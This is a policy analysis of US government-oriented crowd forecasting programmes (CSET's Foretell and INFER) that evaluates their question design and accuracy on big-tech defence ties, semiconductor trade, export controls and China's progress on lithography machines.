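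The revenue outcome is the sum of the five companies' quarterly results. The archive has a score only for an earlier period, the year to mid-2022, in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021). Revenue for that year was $1.468 trillion, and the crowd had given a 29 percent probability to the band containing that figure. The crowd's Brier score was 0.62, compared with 0.92 for an even spread over the 13 bands. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the crowd had cut its mid-2024 forecast to $1.94 trillion by August 2022, much closer to the outcome than its forecast of the previous November.

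The platform lost access to the Bloomberg Government data behind the defense contract forecasts. Other contract totals are not comparable. A Brown University report estimated that military and intelligence agencies awarded $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet between 2018 and 2022. That averages $5.6 billion a year, about four times the crowd's forecast, but it covers more agencies and fewer companies.

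The three yes/no results provide little evidence about accuracy. All of the forecasts were below 25 percent, and any of them is consistent with the event not happening. The crowd did better than either group on the Taiwanese-held feature and worse than the optimists on the drone strike. The crowd later raised its drone forecast to 24 percent, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *U.S. distrust of military/government*.

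Nobody appears to have scored the stakeholders' five-year expectation. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, has since described tech companies as publicly warming to the defense sector, with more of the department's spending going to large tech companies. If that is accurate, the optimists were right about the relationship, even though the sceptics' forecasts of confidence in the military and revenue were closer. Distrust of the military also rose more than either group forecast, and most stakeholders had thought rising distrust would harm the relationship. If the relationship improved anyway, either distrust mattered less than they thought or something else outweighed it, perhaps the threat from China.

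### How far the stakeholders chose

Forecasting programs tend to favour questions that are easy to write and resolve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration taking office in 2025, criticises IARPA's tournaments for focusing on straightforward, data-driven questions at the expense of policy relevance. The memo recommends involving officials from bodies such as the National Security Council in writing the questions, and suggests the RAND Forecasting Initiative as one possible host for a pilot.

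Page writes that CSET's stakeholders "effectively chose what to forecast". They did supply the factors and outcome measures, which is an improvement on questions written only by the people who run a tournament. But CSET chose the specific number used to measure each factor, and its choices depended partly on what data was available. For example, it measured the Defense Department's access to talent by where Carnegie Mellon graduates go to work, partly because the university publishes unusually detailed employment records.

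At least five of the 19 metrics also resemble questions posted on Foretell before the campaign: big tech revenue, the two funding series, conflict in the South China Sea and Chinese flights near Japan. CSET did not need the interviews to find these topics, though the interviews may have confirmed that they mattered. The Gallup question came from a user called Loki and opened in September 2021, after Page and Aiken had published the stakeholders' results for the Pew version. Page later gives the stakeholders' forecasts for the Gallup question but does not explain whether CSET surveyed the stakeholders again.

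The stakeholders were a small, hand-picked group. Of the 19 people CSET names, only two held government posts at the time: Michael Brown of the Defense Innovation Unit and Bess Dopkeen of the House Armed Services Committee. Many others had previously worked for the Defense Department, and two worked at CSET, including Catherine Aiken, who co-wrote the August article. Three more participants stayed anonymous. The list of metrics is therefore better evidence of what well-connected specialists cared about than of what decision-makers wanted.

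Some of what the stakeholders wanted tracked never became a metric. Page says that several of them named AI regulation, the Defense Department's culture and the obstacles facing non-traditional contractors as critical, but that these are hard to measure. A question list from the RAND Forecasting Initiative shows that the platform did ask about individual regulatory events, including whether the US Senate would vote on an antitrust bill for online platforms by a certain date. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022) recommended examining how the department's culture changed over time. Its coauthor James Ryseff was one of CSET's stakeholders. A repeated survey of the department's culture could have given forecasters a series to predict.

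Even contract counts can miss much of the relationship between technology companies and the military. Jack Poulson, another stakeholder, had explained why in an interview for Marketplace's *Contracts between big tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020). Google worked on Project Maven, a drone surveillance program, through the contractor ECS Federal, and the federal procurement records for the work do not mention Google. The campaign's subcontracts metric could not capture such arrangements because it covered only research services and identified companies by location.

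### The indicators chosen for government readers

CSET had considered two more campaigns, on the US tech workforce and on semiconductor trade policy, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues*. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's topic list includes only one issue campaign, the one on Silicon Valley. INFER continued to break large questions into smaller ones, but for AI it took the smaller ones from published reports.

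INFER's first outline of US competitiveness in AI, on a page kept by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, drew on the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. The outline had six factors: strategy, talent, innovation, protection of intellectual property and technology, microelectronics, and associated technologies such as quantum computing. In May 2022, INFER introduced a broader question about which countries would become more competitive. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Who is winning the AI race* (2022) divides that question into research, human capital and technology, using metrics from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

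INFER announced nine questions on this topic over the next six weeks, in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *New question release* (2022) and two posts by Zev Burton, the first of them Burton (2022), in *New question release*:

- **Patents:** the number of AI patents published in China, the number in the United States, and which country or union would publish the second most.
- **Papers:** whether a Chinese institution would have the most AI papers in the top 10 percent, who would come second in citations of "high impact" papers, and how many papers EU institutions would publish.
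- **Skills:** US employers' demand for AI skills, and the US rank in a measure based on the skills people list on LinkedIn.
- **Software:** the share of widely copied AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had EU contributors.

These indicators were easy to compare across countries, but the patent figures were unreliable. In a May post, INFER put Chinese inventors' AI patent filings in 2020 at nearly 21,000. A month later, Burton put China's filings for the same year at just over 2,000. Burton also reported that both countries' totals fell by nearly half in 2021, which he treated as a possible decline in innovation. The drop more likely reflects a delay in the data, since patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing. INFER called patents a measure of commercially successful innovation, but inventors can patent things that never sell.

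The reports for government readers also covered chips. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists four reports between March and September 2022 on whether the United States would regain and keep a two-generation lead in microelectronics, and one in June 2023 on disruption to the semiconductor supply chain. INFER also sent alerts when a forecast moved sharply. Two of the five alerts were about chips, one on plans for new factories and one on China's output of integrated circuits. Related questions on the platform covered Intel's quarterly revenue and the share of equipment makers' revenue from China.

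The same kinds of indicator recur throughout. Six of the 19 metrics in the Silicon Valley campaign track money, four concern military conflict, three measure public attitudes, and three count research papers or graduates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's list of 20 scored entries from 2020 to 2023 adds US–China trade and job postings. Most of these indicators measure inputs to technology or the activity around it.

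None of the campaign's 19 metrics or INFER's nine AI questions covered what AI systems could do or how safely they worked. The closest was the campaign's question about a lethal autonomous drone, which depended on the US military acknowledging a strike. Among the 20 scored entries, the closest to a safety indicator was the share of AI news coverage about privacy and security. INFER's first outline did include capabilities, listing the benchmarks AI research would reach as part of innovation. The platform also had a topic called "Mission: AI Advancement", so other questions may have covered capabilities more.

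INFER's issue reports then moved away from technology. All 17 listed from October 2023 to May 2024 were about Iran or the war in Ukraine.

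## Forecasts on chips, export controls and China's technology sector

China bought most of its advanced chips abroad, and its own chipmakers relied on American, Japanese and Dutch machines. The United States could therefore restrict the chips, the machines or both, and each choice would affect different trade figures. CSET wrote forecast questions to track those figures.

### Four scenarios for separation

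In December 2020, Saif Khan, who studied chip supply chains at CSET, and Michael Page, who led Foretell, described four ways the US and Chinese semiconductor industries might separate. The scenarios differ in whether China keeps access to foreign chips and to foreign chipmaking equipment.

| | China can buy foreign equipment | China cannot buy foreign equipment |
|---|---|---|
| **China can buy foreign chips** | I. China imports chips while building up its own industry | II. China stays dependent on foreign chips |
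| **China cannot buy foreign chips** | III. China makes more of its own chips, many of them older types | IV. China loses access to advanced chips |

In the first scenario, US and allied companies keep their Chinese revenue and spend it on research, but their governments gradually lose leverage. CSET cited a projection that China's share of global chipmaking capacity would grow from 15 percent in 2020 to 24 percent by 2030. In the second, China's plans for advanced factories stall, so Washington can still threaten to cut off chips later. In the third, Washington uses up that leverage, and American chip companies lose their Chinese customers, while equipment makers do well because China subsidises purchases of their machines. In the fourth, both sides suffer and the global supply chain splits in two.

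CSET chose seven metrics to show which way events were moving, four of them trade figures. China's total chip imports show how much it still depends on foreign supply, and US chip exports to China show how much of that supply comes from the United States. If US exports fell while total imports held steady, other countries would probably be filling the gap. The other two trade figures measure the same flows for chipmaking equipment, which affect later years because a machine bought now can make chips for a long time.

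Equipment imports could be high in both the first and third scenarios, because CSET expected a chip ban to push Chinese chipmakers to buy more machines. Only a fall in chip imports would distinguish the third from the first.

The other three metrics were changes in chip export policy, changes in equipment export policy, and the share of the top five equipment makers' revenue that came from China.

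### What the trade questions measured

The table gives the crowd's closing forecasts on the two chip questions.

| Chinese chip imports, 2022 | Crowd | US chip exports to China, 2022 | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $320 billion | 1% | Under $8.5 billion | 7% |
| $320–350 billion | 3% | **$8.5–10 billion (correct)** | 71% |
| $350–380 billion | 20% | $10–11.5 billion | 15% |
| $380–410 billion | 40% | $11.5–13 billion | 6% |
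| **Over $410 billion (correct)** | 36% | Over $13 billion | 2% |

The import forecasts come from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports of* (2021). For 2022, the crowd split almost evenly between the top two bands but slightly preferred the lower one, which was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.61, better than the 0.80 for an even spread across all the bands. The split was reasonable, because China's customs service put chip imports that year at about $416 billion, just above the boundary between the two bands. But imports had been about $433 billion in 2021, so a forecast of no change would have picked the right band. The crowd's mean forecast for 2021 had been $325 billion, more than $100 billion too low, though forecasters made it before the 2020 figures came out.

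The crowd did better on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports of semiconductor* (2021), scoring 0.12, though trade figures for most of 2022 were available when the question closed at the end of that year.

Combining the two answers, as CSET intended, puts US exports at less than 2.5 percent of China's chip imports. This figure greatly understates American leverage. Companies such as Nvidia design chips in the United States and have them made in Taiwan. A chip shipped from Taiwan is not a US export in the customs data, but Washington can still restrict its sale.

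In October 2022 the United States introduced export controls that CSIS, a Washington think tank, described as a comprehensive scheme to hold back China's AI and supercomputing by denying it chips and chipmaking equipment. The rules also barred American engineers from helping with semiconductor manufacturing in China. The policy was close to the fourth scenario, yet China's chip imports for the year landed in the highest band. The controls applied to advanced chips, whereas the import question counted every integrated circuit, including cheap ones for household appliances. An official who relied on the import total could have concluded that little had changed.

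US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell 50 percent from a year earlier in the last quarter of 2022, the first under the new export controls, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Chip equipment exports to China tumble as U.S. pushes decoupling*. Dutch exports fell 44 percent and Japanese exports 16 percent. The platform's equipment questions covered the whole year, so they combined that quarter with three from before the controls. A quarterly question would have shown the drop much more clearly.

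Equipment exports are also harder to count than chip exports. Chips have a single customs code, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the dollar value of U.S. exports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment* added up five codes for equipment.

The revenue metric avoids some of these problems. It uses the accounts of Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which report sales by customer location, regardless of where the machines are built. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the crowd gave a 44 percent probability that China's share of the companies' 2021 revenue would be between 25 and 30 percent, which was the correct range. This measure can also mislead, because China's share rises if sales elsewhere fall.

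### Deadlines and clauses in the export control questions

The answers to questions about policy changes depended heavily on dates and definitions. One of Foretell's early questions was whether the US Commerce Department would add SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to its Entity List by 14 October 2020. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive US technology. The department added SMIC on 18 December, 65 days after the deadline, so the correct answer was no.

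That "no" poorly reflects US policy in the autumn of 2020. In late September, before the deadline, the Commerce Department told American suppliers that they needed licences for some sales to SMIC, but this restriction did not count towards a "yes". A forecaster who expected a listing within months, but after the deadline, should still have given a low probability. A reader could easily have mistaken that for a forecast that the US would not restrict SMIC at all. Asking about several deadlines would have shown whether forecasters expected a later listing or none.

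The same problem affected a question on how many of China's top chipmakers would face new controls in 2021. Counting companies captures more than a yes/no question about one of them, but the count still excluded controls imposed after 2021. The United States added Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese maker of memory chips, to the Entity List in December 2022.

A 2025 RAND Forecasting Initiative question, *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls on advanced*, covered AI chips, cloud access to AI computing, and model weights (the numbers that a trained AI system runs on). The crowd's final forecast was 5 percent, and the question resolved as no.

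Three details limit what that result means:

- **Dates.** The title says "in 2025", but only controls that took effect between 1 May and 31 December counted. This excluded the broad rules on chips and model weights from January, which had prompted the question. It also excluded the licence requirement that Nvidia disclosed in April for sales of its H20 chip to China.
- **Targets.** Controls had to apply broadly, and those aimed at a single country or organisation did not count. A new rule against China alone would have left the answer at no.
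- **Direction.** For model weights, the criteria accepted an "expansion or modification" of the January rules. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind those rules. Read on its own, "modification" might include that, but the question's opening line required new or expanded controls.

The clause on targets is odd in a question relevant to US–China competition, since Washington has often aimed its chip controls at China. The same clause in a 2022 version of the question would probably have excluded the October rules, the most important chip controls of that year. It may have made sense in 2025, when the January rules had introduced worldwide licensing and it was unclear whether the new administration would keep that approach. But the crowd's 5 percent was a forecast about worldwide controls, and an official who read it as the chance of tighter restrictions on China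 would have been badly misled.

### China's attempt to make lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to transfer a circuit pattern from a template, called a mask, to a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material below. Chipmakers repeat this process many times to build up a chip. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer details.

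Two types of lithography machine matter most for advanced chips. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines put very pure water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Chipmakers can use them to produce "7 nanometre" generation chips by printing a layer in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and are needed for today's most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and each has more than 100,000 components. Export controls have kept ASML from selling any to China since 2019.

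In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022), 60 people on INFER forecast whether China's main lithography company, known as SMEE, would add a new machine to the products on its website. A listing is an easily checked sign of progress, but it shows only that the company is offering a machine. SMEE already advertised equipment for 90 nanometre chips, but sales of its 90 nanometre DUV machine have been negligible.

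Two questions from 2024 set a more demanding test. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, helped develop them for a project on the effects of US export controls, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative explained. Forecasters estimated whether a Chinese organisation would:

- produce immersion DUV machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026
- produce or sell EUV machines capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030

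In early November 2024, the crowd gave the DUV machine a 25 percent chance and the EUV machine 32 percent, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). The page belongs to one user, who gave the DUV machine 20 percent and the EUV machine 5 percent. Both questions were still open, so the final figures may differ.

RAND chose not to score either question because its researchers wanted a longer horizon than the platform could accommodate. This let forecasters look ahead to 2030, which is more useful to policymakers than predicting the next quarter's trade data, but it also removed the main reward for accuracy.

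The deadline for the DUV question has passed, and public evidence suggests the answer was no. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. If so, a 25 percent forecast was on the right side of 50 percent but was fairly high for something still some way off.

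### The crowd against a panel of experts

Dang's team planned to compare the crowd with RAND's own analysts. In May 2026, RAND published *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, which assesses crowd forecasting alongside the Delphi method, where experts make estimates in rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others think. A crowd is larger and cheaper to consult than a Delphi panel, but the panel can include people who know how lithography machines work.

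ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a short third-party summary, reports that the experts did slightly better, that both groups identified similar factors, and that the experts stressed how little time China had. The experts' slight lead is weak evidence for preferring an expert panel. Only the 2026 question could have been answered by the time RAND published. Since that single event did not happen, the group that gave it the lower probability counts as "more accurate", even if it was too pessimistic about everything.

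AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate, appeared the following month. It uses ASML's history to estimate how long China might need for each technology. One method adds the time the global industry needed to develop the technology to the year China's effort began. The other matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML then took to reach commercial production.

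| Method | Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | EUV for 5 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the industry's development | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Closest past ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese government project had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that could produce light but not working chips. The AI Futures Project judged it similar to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. Commercial production of 5 nanometre chips with ASML's machines began in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. The same interval, counted from 2025, would put Chinese production at 2037 to 2039.

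These dates look far more pessimistic than the crowd's forecasts, but part of the gap comes from wording. RAND's questions were about machines that could process a certain number of wafers an hour. The AI Futures Project forecast when chipmakers would use Chinese machines in large-scale commercial production, which normally comes later.

For DUV, this could explain much of the difference. The AI Futures Project compares the machine Yuliangsheng hopes to produce in 2027 with one that ASML first shipped in 2009. Such a machine might meet RAND's speed requirement years before Chinese factories could use domestic equipment to make 7 nanometre chips in quantity.

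Wording explains less of the gap on EUV. ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2017, three years before 5 nanometre production began. Subtracting three years from the earliest date in the table gives 2034, still well past RAND's deadline. To meet that deadline, China would have to go from its 2025 prototype to a high-volume machine in under five years, a step that took ASML nine to 11 years. The crowd's 32 percent seems high to me given that comparison, though forecasters in 2024 did not know about the prototype.

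One company's history is a narrow basis for any forecast, and China has both advantages and disadvantages compared with ASML. Chinese engineers can skip approaches that failed, such as ASML's early use of xenon in its light source. They have also hired former ASML employees and bought second-hand parts, and a state fund with $48 billion to invest has named lithography as a target. But China's suppliers of optics and materials have much less experience than ASML's, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to risk production on domestic machines. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project treats its dates as starting points, but it argues that anyone forecasting success in the 2020s needs strong evidence.

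It calls the RAND and Metaculus forecasts useful but sensitive to wording. It cites a question on Metaculus, another public forecasting site, that depends on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine". A single prototype might satisfy that phrase many years before China could produce such machines in quantity. The term "pre-commercial" is just as broad, since it could describe ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019.

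RAND's speed requirements were more precise, but they did not match Dang's definition of success, which was domestic equipment that could meet all of China's needs for advanced AI chips. One Chinese company could build a fast enough machine, perhaps with foreign parts, while the country remained far short of that goal.

A smuggled machine would not count as Chinese production either, however useful it was. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026, *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*). ASML denied it, and nobody has published supporting evidence.

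For future forecasts, the AI Futures Project recommends tracking how many domestic machines Chinese chipmakers use on real wafers. This number is harder to check than a website listing or a stated speed, because Chinese companies disclose little about their factories, but it is much closer to what US officials need to know.
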